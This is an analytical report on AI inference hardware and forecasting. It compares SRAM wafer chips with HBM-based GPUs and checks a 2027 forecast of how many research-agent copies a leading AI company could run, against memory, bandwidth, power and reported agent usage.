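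The specifications are well supported, but the prices are less certain. Stratechery and Golden et al. give the same figures for the wafer as Dean. Dean's H100 figures average two versions, the more common of which has 80 GB of memory and 3.35 TB a second of bandwidth. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H100 at $26,000, but that covers only the chip module, while Dean's price includes the server and networking. With Epoch AI's price and the more common version, the wafer's bandwidth per dollar falls to 65 times the H100's, and its memory capacity per dollar falls to 1/175 of the H100's (own arithmetic). Dean's price for the wafer is a rough estimate, and a large customer may well pay less.

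The wafer and the H100 provide about the same arithmetic per dollar. Golden and colleagues list the wafer's peak speed as 63 times that of an H100, and at Dean's prices it costs 62.5 times as much. The wafer therefore can't produce tokens more cheaply than GPUs that already have a full batch and are limited by arithmetic. But it reaches that limit with about 6 copies of a dense 16-bit model, while GPUs need several hundred (own calculation). If the wafer could use all of its arithmetic capacity, it would serve a few very fast copies at the same cost per token as GPUs serving many slow ones.

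Bandwidth alone is therefore a poor measure for forecasters once SRAM chips are involved. By Dean's bandwidth count, one WSE-3 equals 5,800 H100s. Epoch AI estimated in March 2026 that all the world's AI chips had a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB a second. About 3,300 WSE-3s would match that but would hold only as much data as about 760 B200s (own arithmetic).

### How many users make a wafer worthwhile

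A trillion weights at 4 bits take up 500 GB and need 12 wafers, which together cost about $30 million. The wafers have 28 GB left for caches, enough for only six Kimi K2.6 agents with 128,000 tokens of text each. The same money would buy 75 machines with eight B200s each. They could hold almost 16,000 such agents, although each agent would get at most 44 tokens a second (own arithmetic).

Adding agents to the wafer is also expensive. Each additional agent with a text of that length needs 4.5 GB of memory, which costs about $255,000 on the wafer and $1,250 on a B200. To match the B200's cost per token, the wafer would have to write about 9,000 tokens a second for each agent. Even at a quarter of Dean's price, it would have to write more than 2,000 (own arithmetic). SRAM is therefore a very poor choice for running many agents with long texts.

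The comparison is very different at speeds where a GPU machine can serve only one copy. With TileRT, eight B200s reach about 500 tokens a second for a single copy of GLM-5. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives the model's size as 744 billion weights, which at 8 bits each would fit on 18 wafers with 48 GB to spare. Those wafers would cost about $45 million. The same money would buy 112 of the B200 machines, which together would write 56,000 tokens a second. At an assumed 2,000 tokens a second per copy, the wafers would match the GPUs' cost per token with 28 copies, and each copy would run four times as fast. If each token needed as much cache as it does in Kimi, the spare memory would hold about 49,000 tokens of text per copy (own arithmetic).

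It would also take at least 18 copies to keep all the wafers busy, since each copy occupies only one wafer at a time. Wafers are therefore worth buying to run dozens of copies that must be faster than GPUs can manage. With only a handful of copies, the owner pays a high premium for the extra speed, and with thousands, the caches no longer fit on the wafers.

Golden and colleagues' calculations support this. For Llama 3.1 70B with 128,000 tokens of text, Cerebras offered the best combination of speed and energy use at small batches, but GPUs, TPUs and chips from SambaNova, another start-up, did better at larger ones. For the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, the H100 and AMD's MI300 were already competitive with a single copy.

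### Measured speed and power

Golden and colleagues also measured how fast different systems run Llama 3.1 8B at a small batch size. The speeds below are relative to an H100.

| System | Time per token | Speed | Memory bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| SambaNova SN-40 | 49% | 2.1 times | 0.6 times |
| Groq | 30% | 3.3 times | 24 times |
| Cerebras CS-3 (one WSE-3 wafer) | 23% | 4.4 times | 6,300 times |

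The wafer was only 4.4 times as fast as an H100, despite having far more memory bandwidth. An H100 needs at least 4.8 milliseconds to read the model's weights at 16 bits, so the wafer must have taken at least 1.1 milliseconds per token. The wafer spends less than a thousandth of that time reading the weights (own arithmetic). Nearly all the rest must be some kind of delay that faster memory can't shorten.

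SambaNova's result also suggests that bandwidth is only part of the explanation. Its chip was twice as fast as an H100, even though it reads its main memory more slowly. SambaNova's design combines many operations into one, which avoids some of the delays between them. However, the researchers used commercial services for SambaNova and Groq, and each service may have been running on an unknown number of chips working together.

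The test probably understates what Cerebras can do. The researchers ran the wafer themselves, using public tools written mainly for training, while Cerebras has a strong incentive to tune its commercial service more carefully. OpenAI advertises up to 14 times the standard speed for its fastest service, which runs on Cerebras chips. But the test also favored Cerebras in two ways. It included no Blackwell chips, and it used an 8-billion-weight model, which fits on a single wafer and so avoids the exchanges between wafers that a large model requires.

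In power measurements, SRAM chips compare well with GPUs only if they stay busy. For the same peak arithmetic speed, the wafer's rated power is about half that of H100s. But it draws its full rated power during decode and 80% when idle. Idle GPUs from Nvidia and AMD draw about 20% of their rated power, and SambaNova's system draws 40%. Golden and colleagues calculate that a wafer has to be busy 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s.

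A single agent wouldn't keep a wafer that busy. With AgentPerf's typical turn of 150 tokens and a one-second tool call, a wafer generating 1,000 tokens a second would be working 13% of the time. Three agents taking turns would keep it working more than 34% of the time (own arithmetic). If tool calls take minutes, as a training experiment would, the operator needs many more agents per wafer, and their caches may not fit.

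In a test of small matrix multiplication, Groq's chip was 14 times as fast as an H100, but it drew up to 19 times as much power as other chips in the test.

### The cost of memory

HBM has become the largest part of the cost of making an AI chip. For chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The processor's share stayed at 13–14%, while the share for packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, fell from 19% to 15%. If all the cost estimates were off in the least favourable direction, memory's share could range from 42% to 62% at the start and from 54% to 73% at the end, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

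Total spending on AI chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase, partly because newer chips carry more memory. A B300 has 288 GB, compared with 141 GB on an H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*.

Leaving out HBM wouldn't save buyers of Nvidia chips much at current prices. Memory accounts for roughly $3,200 of a B200's production cost, about half the total. That is 6% of the $50,000 that Dean assumes a buyer pays (own arithmetic). The saving matters more to companies that design their own chips and pay closer to production cost.

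Supply may be a stronger argument for SRAM than price. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes HBM, most of which is made by three companies, as perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. SRAM chips use the same kind of factory capacity as processors. That capacity was not a bottleneck in 2025. Dean estimates that AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023, and would use no more than about 40% by 2027. An AI company that can't get more HBM chips could therefore still add SRAM chips to its stock.

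Adiletta and colleagues propose HBM stacks with far less capacity but more bandwidth per dollar, which might avoid the choice between SRAM and today's HBM. Makers would remove storage that adds nothing to bandwidth, which also shortens the wires inside the stack and saves energy. One version would hold 0.77 GB and read 256 GB a second. Reading its whole contents would take 3 milliseconds, compared with microseconds for SRAM and tens of milliseconds for ordinary HBM. They estimate that it would provide five times as much bandwidth per dollar as HBM3e, the version of HBM on recent GPUs, although each gigabyte would cost 1.8 times as much.

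In simulations, a system built around this memory ran Llama 3 405B with up to 45 times less delay per token than H100s using the same power. Nobody has built the system or the memory, and simulations of new designs tend to leave out problems that appear in practice. But the idea is sensible, because fast agents need more memory capacity than SRAM can affordably provide and much less than a rack of GPUs has.

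### Deals and deliveries

AI companies have started paying for speed on a large scale. Cerebras now runs models for OpenAI, and *AI accelerators advanced compute* puts the planned deployment at 750 megawatts. Cerebras went public on 14 May 2026, according to TrendForce (2026). Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, absorbed Groq's chip business in a deal that Peake puts at $20 billion and calls an "acquihire", a purchase made largely to get a company's staff.

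Nvidia's deal is stronger evidence than OpenAI's purchase, because Nvidia would be unlikely to spend that much on SRAM chips if it expected its GPUs alone to serve the fast end of the market. But Nvidia may also have wanted to remove a competitor. OpenAI's purchase could partly reflect a shortage of GPUs. It is also fairly small compared with OpenAI's other plans, at an eighth the size of its 6-gigawatt agreement with AMD (own arithmetic).

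Far more of the cloud companies' chips have shipped. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had as much computing power as 2 million H100s, twice the computing power shipped the quarter before. Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million Trainium chips and has arranged to use up to a million TPUs, according to Peake.

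The more unusual designs are at an earlier stage, except for Cerebras, which is on its third generation of chips. Nvidia's first product from the Groq deal, the Groq 3 LPX, was due to reach the market later in 2026. Another start-up, d-Matrix, planned its first widely available chip for the same year, and MatX and Etched were still developing theirs.

In a 2025 forecast, Dean expects the leading AI company to run its research agents mostly on specialised inference chips by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. That comes to about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 1% of the 100 million he projects worldwide (own arithmetic). The 1% excludes the specialised chips that other companies and ordinary customers would use. He expects specialised chips to raise the efficiency of the average AI chip only marginally, from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100. The chip he imagines for the leading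 company keeps its memory in HBM rather than SRAM.

### Why GPUs may keep most of the work

Specialised chips can become outdated before they are ready. Designing one takes 12 to 18 months, so its designers have to predict which kinds of attention and number formats developers will be using when it arrives. Model size matters even more for SRAM. Dean expected frontier models in early 2027 to be equivalent to dense models with 10 trillion weights, which would need 114 wafers at 4 bits, or about $285 million per instance. By the end of 2027, he expected better algorithms to shrink the best models to 2 trillion weights, which would fit on 23 wafers (own arithmetic). Whether SRAM suits the most capable models therefore depends a lot on whether those models keep growing.

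Software has been a serious obstacle for outside users. Golden and colleagues spent about a year and a half, with repeated compiler problems, getting a Llama model to run on nine racks of Groq chips, and they could run only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand. Groq's tools supported a few hundred of the more than 3,000 operations in PyTorch, the standard software for building models, and lacked its usual attention operation. Preparing a model for Groq's chips could take 4,500 seconds, and took longer with more chips. The researchers could not change the batch size on the wafer or on Groq's chips.

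These problems matter less to a company like OpenAI, which can have the chipmaker's engineers adapt each model. The cost of that work is small when a company runs one model on thousands of chips. It is much larger for researchers who want to try a new design every week. A company that wants AI agents to invent new kinds of model may be in the same position. Golden and colleagues suggest that language models could write much of the missing software themselves.

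GPUs are also improving quickly. Between the H100 and the B200, bandwidth per dollar rose by 78% and capacity per dollar by 71%. Dean's wafer for 2027 improves both by only about 16%, even though he calls his assumption about denser SRAM optimistic (own calculation from his prices). Better GPU software could also remove some of the specialised chips' speed advantage. A threefold gain like TileRT's would almost eliminate Groq's lead in the Llama 3.1 8B test, if it carried over to such a small model.

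## From a stock of chips to a number of agents

To estimate how many research agents a company could run, a forecaster starts with the number of chips it owns and the share it gives to those agents. The chips' memory bandwidth and capacity are usually public. The size of the model determines how many bytes of weights the chips have to read, and the length of the agents' texts determines the size of each KV cache. The forecaster then chooses how many chips each model instance spans and how many copies it serves. The rest is arithmetic:

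serial speed = chips per instance × bandwidth per chip ÷ (weight bytes + copies per instance × cache bytes)

number of copies = (chips for research agents ÷ chips per instance) × copies per instance

An instance's weights and caches must also fit in its chips' memory. The formulas leave out arithmetic, prefill and the delays between chips, so real systems usually do worse. Speculative decoding can make up some of the loss.

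Older estimates were simpler. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that the chips used to train GPT-4 could then run 300,000 copies of it in parallel, each producing 10 words a second. This assumes the chips do nothing else, but a company also needs chips to train its next model, run experiments and serve customers.

### AI 2027's calculation

Dean's forecast from April 2025 goes through all of these steps for a leading AI company in 2027. He expects the company to use an average of 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter and to give 6% of them to research agents, up from 1% in 2024 and 4% in 2026. He doesn't go above 6% because a larger share would leave the company with plenty of research labour but too few chips for experiments. The 6% comes to about 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 4,000 of his imagined inference chips.

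Each of these chips has 17.8 TB of memory and can read 720 TB a second. The model's 10 trillion weights take up 5 TB at 4 bits each. Dean reserves 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for caches. With an average text of 20,000 tokens, he fits 440 copies on each chip, so each cache takes up 25 GB. To produce one token for every copy, the chip reads the weights and all the caches, a total of 16 TB. It can do this 45 times a second, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second. At this slow extreme, 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies.

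At the fast extreme, he spreads each instance of the model over 10 chips and runs only 10 copies on it. Generating one token for each copy then requires reading about 5.3 TB, nearly all of it weights. The 10 chips together read 7,200 TB a second, so each of his 1,000 fast copies generates about 1,350 tokens a second.

The actual forecast for early 2027 lies between these extremes, at 300,000 copies with 230 tokens a second each on 4,000 chips. Dean reads this point off a curve and doesn't show a calculation for it, but the formulas give the same numbers if each instance spans four chips (own arithmetic):

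- 4,000 chips make 1,000 instances, each with 300 copies.
- For each round of tokens, an instance reads 5 TB of weights and 300 caches of 25 GB, or 12.5 TB in all.
- Four chips read 2,880 TB a second, which is enough for 230 rounds.

Each instance would use less than a fifth of its 71 TB of memory. For the second quarter, with 6,000 chips, six per instance and 400 copies per instance, the formula gives 288 tokens a second, and Dean forecasts 290.

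### An unstated saving in the cache

The 25 GB cache doesn't follow from the model that Dean describes, which has 250 layers and a hidden dimension of 50,000. The hidden dimension is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token in each layer, and in the original design of attention the keys and the values each contain that many numbers. At 4 bits per number, the cache for 20,000 tokens would be:

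2 × 250 layers × 50,000 numbers × 0.5 bytes × 20,000 tokens = 250 GB

So the forecast contains a tenfold saving that Dean doesn't mention. Without it, each chip could hold 44 copies instead of 440, and the slow extreme would shrink to 44,000 copies on 1,000 chips. The speed would stay at 45 tokens a second, because the chips would still read the same number of bytes.

The saving is reasonable, because grouped-query attention shrinks Mistral Large 2's cache twelvefold and latent attention can save more. Dean's cache of 1.25 MB per token is large by current standards, about 36 times the size of Kimi K2.6's (own arithmetic). Part of the difference is justified, since a model with 10 trillion weights would have more and wider layers than Kimi. But if developers keep shrinking the cache, 25 GB may be too high an estimate for a text of 20,000 tokens.

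### Longer texts and smaller models

The assumption about text length is weaker. The median request in the AgentX benchmark has 88,000 tokens of input, more than four times Dean's average, and Epoch AI assumes 262,000 for its index. The table changes one part of the early-2027 calculation at a time, keeping the 4,000 chips and four chips per instance. It shows how many copies could still get 230 tokens a second and how fast 300,000 copies would run (own arithmetic).

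| Change | Weights | Cache per copy | Copies at 230 tokens a second | Speed with 300,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 TB | 25 GB | 300,000 | 230 |
| No saving in the cache | 5 TB | 250 GB | 30,000 | does not fit |
| Texts of 88,000 tokens | 5 TB | 110 GB | 68,000 | 76 |
| Texts of 262,000 tokens | 5 TB | 328 GB | 23,000 | does not fit |
| Weights at 8 bits | 10 TB | 25 GB | 100,000 | 165 |
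| 2 trillion weights, same cache | 1 TB | 25 GB | 460,000 | 339 |
| 2 trillion weights, smaller cache | 1 TB | 8.6 GB | 1.3 million | 808 |

With texts as long as AgentX's, the company could run fewer than a quarter as many agents at the same speed. The table has a row for 8-bit weights because Dean's summary table describes the model as 8-bit, although his calculation uses 4 bits.

Using a smaller model allows many more copies only if its cache shrinks too. In Dean's early-2027 arrangement, caches account for 60% of the bytes that the chips read, so cutting the weights by four-fifths raises the number of copies by only about half. If the smaller model also has proportionally fewer and narrower layers, as the last row assumes, its cache shrinks to about a third and the number of copies more than quadruples.

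### Arithmetic, delays and real bandwidth

Dean calculates speeds from bandwidth alone, but at this batch size a dense model also nearly reaches the chips' arithmetic limit. He rates his chip as equal to 100 H100s, so it should do about 400,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, assuming that going from 8-bit to 4-bit precision doubles the speed. One round of tokens for 300 copies takes 6,000 trillion operations, which would occupy four chips for about 3.8 of the 4.3 milliseconds available. Epoch AI fitted its model to benchmark runs and found that real chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed. At that rate the round would take 5.8 milliseconds, and each copy would get about 170 tokens a second instead of 230 (own arithmetic).

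Delays between chips matter mainly at the fast extreme. With four exchanges per layer, 250 layers need 1,000 exchanges per token, which add a millisecond even if each takes only a microsecond. This would lower the fast extreme from 1,350 to about 575 tokens a second and the early-2027 speed from 230 to about 190 (own arithmetic). Dean says he didn't fully consider these delays but is relatively confident that they wouldn't change his curves much, which seems right except at the fast end.

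Benchmarks suggest that current chips achieve only about 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, which could lower the estimate further, to about 70 tokens a second for each copy (own arithmetic). Speculative decoding could make up for this. Epoch AI says the best implementations triple decode throughput at a given batch size, but only while the chips have spare computing capacity, and a dense model serving 300 copies leaves little.

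For the dense model that Dean describes, 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second is therefore probably too optimistic. But companies are unlikely to run such a model. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active weights, at most 3% of Dean's 10 trillion. A sparse model needs far less arithmetic per token, and its cache can be much smaller too. The errors in the forecast therefore partly cancel out, although nobody outside the companies can say how well.

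### Two answers for the end of 2027

Dean gives two different results for late 2027. In his table, 10,000 chips run 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. In his summary, about 1 million copies run at 50 times human thinking speed, which he equates with 500 words a second. That is about 670 tokens a second at three-quarters of a word per token, so total output in the summary is 2.6 times that in the table (own arithmetic).

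Part of the difference in speed may come from how human thinking speed is defined. Epoch AI puts it at 380 words a minute, which makes 430 tokens a second about 50 times as fast as a person. Dean's 500 words a second implies a human speed of 600 words a minute. But this doesn't explain the other 400,000 copies.

The result depends on whether the cache shrinks with the model. If the model shrinks to 2 trillion weights, as Dean expects, but the cache stays at 25 GB, ten chips can serve 600 copies at 450 tokens a second, close to the figure in the table. If the cache shrinks too, as in the last row above, the same ten chips have enough bandwidth to serve 1,000 copies at about 750 tokens a second. That would be consistent with the summary, though to reach 670 tokens a second, the arithmetic units would have to run at about two-thirds of their top speed (own arithmetic). Both results are possible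 on Dean's assumptions, so anyone citing one should say which cache size it assumes.

### A second estimate from electricity

Measurements on real chips provide a check on the estimate for an imagined chip. Dean assumes that data centres need 700 watts per H100-equivalent in 2026, so his 400,000 H100-equivalents for research agents would use about 280 megawatts. NVIDIA's AgentPerf result for the GB300 comes to roughly 27,000 agents per megawatt, including power for the rest of the data centre. At that rate, a company could run about 7.6 million agents at 20 tokens a second on 280 megawatts (own arithmetic).

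The 7.6 million agents are 25 times as many as in Dean's forecast, but each would be less than a tenth as fast. Allowing for time spent waiting for tools, they together write about 133 million tokens a second. If total output stayed the same when each agent ran at 230 tokens a second, the chips could serve about 580,000 copies at once. But SemiAnalysis measured a thirtyfold drop in throughput when speed rose from 25 to 260 tokens a second, and such a drop would leave only about 19,000 copies (own arithmetic). Dean's 300,000 falls within this very wide range.

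Dean's imagined chips have an advantage at high speeds. The same 280 megawatts could power about 133,000 GB300s with a combined bandwidth of 1.1 million TB a second, compared with 2.9 million for Dean's 4,000 chips (own arithmetic). But the AgentPerf agents ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a sparse model that is much easier to serve than Dean's model.

An estimate based on older hardware is far lower. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes 650 watts per agent, or about 1,500 agents per megawatt. It also assumes that eight H200-class chips generate only 1,500 tokens a second and serve 15 agents, so each agent gets about 100 tokens a second. It estimates 15.4 million agents worldwide from 10 gigawatts of inference power, but only 6.8 million from a count of chips. This is weak evidence because it is a personal site's rough estimate, but it shows that a figure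 for agents per megawatt means little without the speed and the chip.

### Counting workers instead of copies

Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that OpenAI's chips could support about 7 million "digital workers", meaning the number of human workers they could match on tasks that AI can already do. The 90% interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million. This method starts from tokens per day and does not account for how fast each copy runs.

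Epoch AI combines two calculations into a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI. The first is based on OpenAI's chips, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, of which 44% are used to run models. At 5–30% of their rated speed, these chips do about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second is based on the 4 billion messages ChatGPT sends a day, with 4,000 tokens each. Other software that uses the model adds a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion tokens.

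Converting tokens into workers is the harder step. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens a day, and at that rate OpenAI's tokens would match 80 million workers. But models often need more words than people do. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour workday would then take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could match only 2.4 to 24 million workers. The estimate of 7 million combines both conversions.

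Other forecasters have divided a company's computing power by that of a human brain. Assuming the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's chips would be equivalent to only about 100,000 workers. The methods give such different results that a count of "workers" is nearly useless unless the term is defined.

In Dean's forecast, 300,000 copies write 69 million tokens a second, or about 6 trillion a day if they never stop. By the same conversions, that is equivalent to 25 million workers based on thinking speed, or between 0.7 and 7 million based on the METR tasks (own arithmetic). The METR figures seem the better guide, because they measure how much a model has to write to complete a task. But they cover only tasks that the model can complete, and GPT-5 could not have done most of an AI researcher's work.

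### The world's chips and the demand for tokens

In October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of how many AI agents all the chips shipped through 2027 could run. Because HBM limits chip production, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) converts projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027 into a number of GB300s and then into agents. The memory could support 33 to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, and nearly 2 billion with cheap models, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026). The choice of model therefore affects the number of agents more than any uncertainty about the chips does. Li and Bye add that slow construction of data centres could delay some of this capacity.

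This agrees fairly well with Dean's estimates. In his scenario, the leading company gives about 1% of the world's computing power to research agents at the end of 2027. One percent of 33–171 million is 330,000 to 1.7 million agents, a range that includes both of his results, 600,000 and 1 million (own arithmetic). The estimates agree only on the number of agents, since his would probably run much faster than Epoch AI's.

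A company's research agents compete for chips with its customers. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared the number of tokens the world's chips could write with the number people might want. To estimate supply, it assumed that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, all ran Kimi K2.6 at 35 or more tokens a second per user. We calculated the last two columns ourselves, using exactly 35 tokens a second.

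| Input tokens per request | Output tokens a second, all chips | Copies at 35 tokens a second | Copies per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 168 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

The middle row is close to the 57.5 agents per GB300 that NVIDIA measured, although that result was for a different model, a lower speed and texts of about 27,000 tokens. The last row is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI treated each request as a single turn, so the chips had to process all 128,000 input tokens from scratch, while a real agent would already have most of them in its KV cache.

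The demand estimate is based on heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts into about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Some software engineers at Apple can reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If all of the roughly 14 million engineers who use AI every day used tokens at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Most of them presumably use far less today, so this range is closer to potential demand than to actual use.

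Epoch AI estimates that demand is growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. For requests with 25,000 input tokens, demand would overtake supply in less than five months from the high estimate and in about three years from the low one (own arithmetic, counting from a common date). For the longest requests, demand may already exceed supply. In a shortage, a chip running a research agent could earn more by serving customers, so a company might give its own agents a smaller share than Dean assumes. A company that expected its agents to speed up research greatly might give them a larger share.

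### Has the chip stock grown as forecast?

Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 18 million at the end of that year, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's estimate of past growth was higher, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to a March 2026 report by Mreža, *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci* ("Global AI capacity is doubling every seven months").

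Dean's forecast would be far too low if growth had continued at that rate, but newer figures are closer to his 2.25, which describes growth from 2025 on. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. Total 8-bit capacity grew at a similar rate, 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

Dean's estimate of the stock's size also looks about right. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the stock exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents and needed more than 10 gigawatts of power. Dean's figures for the end of 2025 were 18 million and 15 gigawatts. Another year of 2.6-fold growth would raise 15 million to 39 million, close to his 40 million for the end of 2026 (own arithmetic).

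Memory bandwidth is a better guide to the number of agents, and it has grown faster. Epoch AI estimated in March 2026 that total bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year, with a range of 4.0 to 4.5. It multiplied each quarter's shipments by the bandwidth of each chip, and had to estimate how many of Nvidia's older chips were H200s because Nvidia reports them together with H100s. The total covers chips that manufacturers have shipped, some of which may not be running yet, and leaves out Groq and Cerebras. Dean was right to expect bandwidth to grow faster than arithmetic, but the total still comes to only about 4.7 TB a second for each of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, while his chip has 7.2 (own arithmetic).

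The leading company may be somewhat behind Dean's forecast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, more than the 1 million Dean expected the leader to use on average in 2025. For 2026, Patel's interviewer in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic together would add around 4 gigawatts. If OpenAI gets half of that and each H100-equivalent draws 700 watts, it would end the year with about 4.6 million (own arithmetic), but Dean forecasts that the leader will use 7 million in the following quarter. This comparison relies on the interviewer's rough figure and an assumed split, so it can only show that the forecast is roughly the right size.

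### How many agents the companies run now

Far fewer agents seem to be running than the chips could support. By late 2026, Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents at once on its main internal platform, a tenth of the 300,000 copies Dean forecasts for the leading company a few months later. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Dean's copies are all writing at any given moment, while some of Anthropic's agents are presumably waiting for tools, and the company may run others elsewhere. Anthropic's agents are probably also slower than Dean's copies. Spot checks by Epoch AI found that Claude Opus 4.7 writes 40 to 45 tokens a second at standard speed, and fast mode would raise that to little more than 100.

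A lack of chips probably isn't what keeps the number of agents at 30,000. At AgentPerf's 57.5 agents per GB300, they would need about 520 chips. Even at 5 agents per chip, the low estimate for 60 tokens a second, they would need 6,000 chips (own arithmetic). Anthropic's models may need several times more memory per agent than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the company uses over a million chips.

OpenAI publishes hours and spending rather than a number of agents. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Until June, the ratio had been below one. By October, use had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to the press report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*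 (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own"). That equals about two agents running day and night for each researcher (own arithmetic).

Use varies over the day and between people. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least 4 agents at the same time, and over 10% ran at least 16. These are daily peaks and include subagents, so adding them up would greatly overstate the average number running.

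The table shows how much the agents would have cost each day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The August and October figures come from OpenAI, and the September figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

| 2026 | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
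| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

Median spending quadrupled in two months, which fits Epoch AI's finding that this spending had recently been doubling roughly every month. Running time grew much more slowly, from 3.1 to 5.7 agent-workdays, doubling about every 2.3 months. An hour of an agent's time therefore seems to have become about twice as expensive (own arithmetic). The agents may have switched to more expensive models, written faster or worked with longer texts. A forecaster who used spending to measure the number of agents would have overestimated how fast that number grew.

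A well-documented case of heavy use shows how many agents such spending can buy. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* (2026) describes a three-person team at the open-source project OpenClaw that ran about 100 coding agents for 30 days. The agents made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens, an average of about 79,000 tokens per request, which is close to AgentX's median. Each agent cost about $435 a day, so $2,400 would pay for five or six agents for a day, and $23,000 for about 53 (own arithmetic).

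The team used fast mode. Its leader, Peter Steinberger, says that standard speed would have cost about $300,000 in total, or $100 a day for each agent. That implies fast mode cost more than four times as much, although OpenAI's coding agent charged only 2.5 times as many credits for it at the time. If fast mode cost 2.5 times as much, each agent would have cost about $174 a day at standard speed (own arithmetic).

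Prices are a poor guide to how many chips the agents occupy. The podcast host who interviewed Patel put the cost of renting computing power at $10 to $13 billion a year per gigawatt. At the upper figure, $2,400 a day would rent about 67 kilowatts, enough for about 32 GB300s (own arithmetic). That seems far too many for the median researcher's few agents, since a single GB300 can serve dozens of agents on an open model. Either OpenAI's list prices are well above its costs or its models need far more hardware per agent than open ones, and probably both are true.

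A survey in OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) gives a rare indication of how much computing power researchers think agents are worth. The median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months. That is five times the 6% Dean gives to research agents in 2027. People answer such questions loosely, and OpenAI didn't take any chips away. But if the answers are roughly honest, OpenAI's researchers would accept a much larger share than 6% for agents, as long as the agents were good enough to use it. In October, agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight.

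## When faster agents beat more agents

A company can use the chips it has set aside for research agents to run many slow agents or fewer fast ones. If both wrote the same total number of tokens, the fast agents would be at least as useful. Ten agents at 50 tokens a second can work on ten problems in parallel. One agent at 500 tokens a second can work through the same problems one after another in the same total time, and it can use the earlier answers on the later problems. It can also use its full speed on a single long chain of reasoning, which the ten slow agents can't do.

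Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) that some problems are inherently serial, so parallel computing cannot replace speed. Most research projects probably combine serial and parallel work. Suppose a project consists of 1,000 one-hour tasks, and the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order has 100 of them. A single agent needs 1,000 hours. Adding agents can cut this to 100 hours at best. Doubling every agent's speed halves the time for any number of agents (own arithmetic).

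Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the limit, where p is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel:

speed-up from N agents = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)

If p is 95%, no number of agents can finish the job more than 20 times sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI agents that work for people, and treats the novel part of a task as the serial part because a person has to think it through. It also cites Brooks's law, a software engineering rule that communication effort grows with the square of the number of people on a project. Gustafson's law is more favourable to large teams, because a larger team can get through more routine work in the same time even if it doesn't finish a fixed job much sooner.

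In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished a speed superintelligence from a collective one. The first can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. The second consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists today. He thought collectives did best on problems that divide easily into parts, which the members can solve and check independently.

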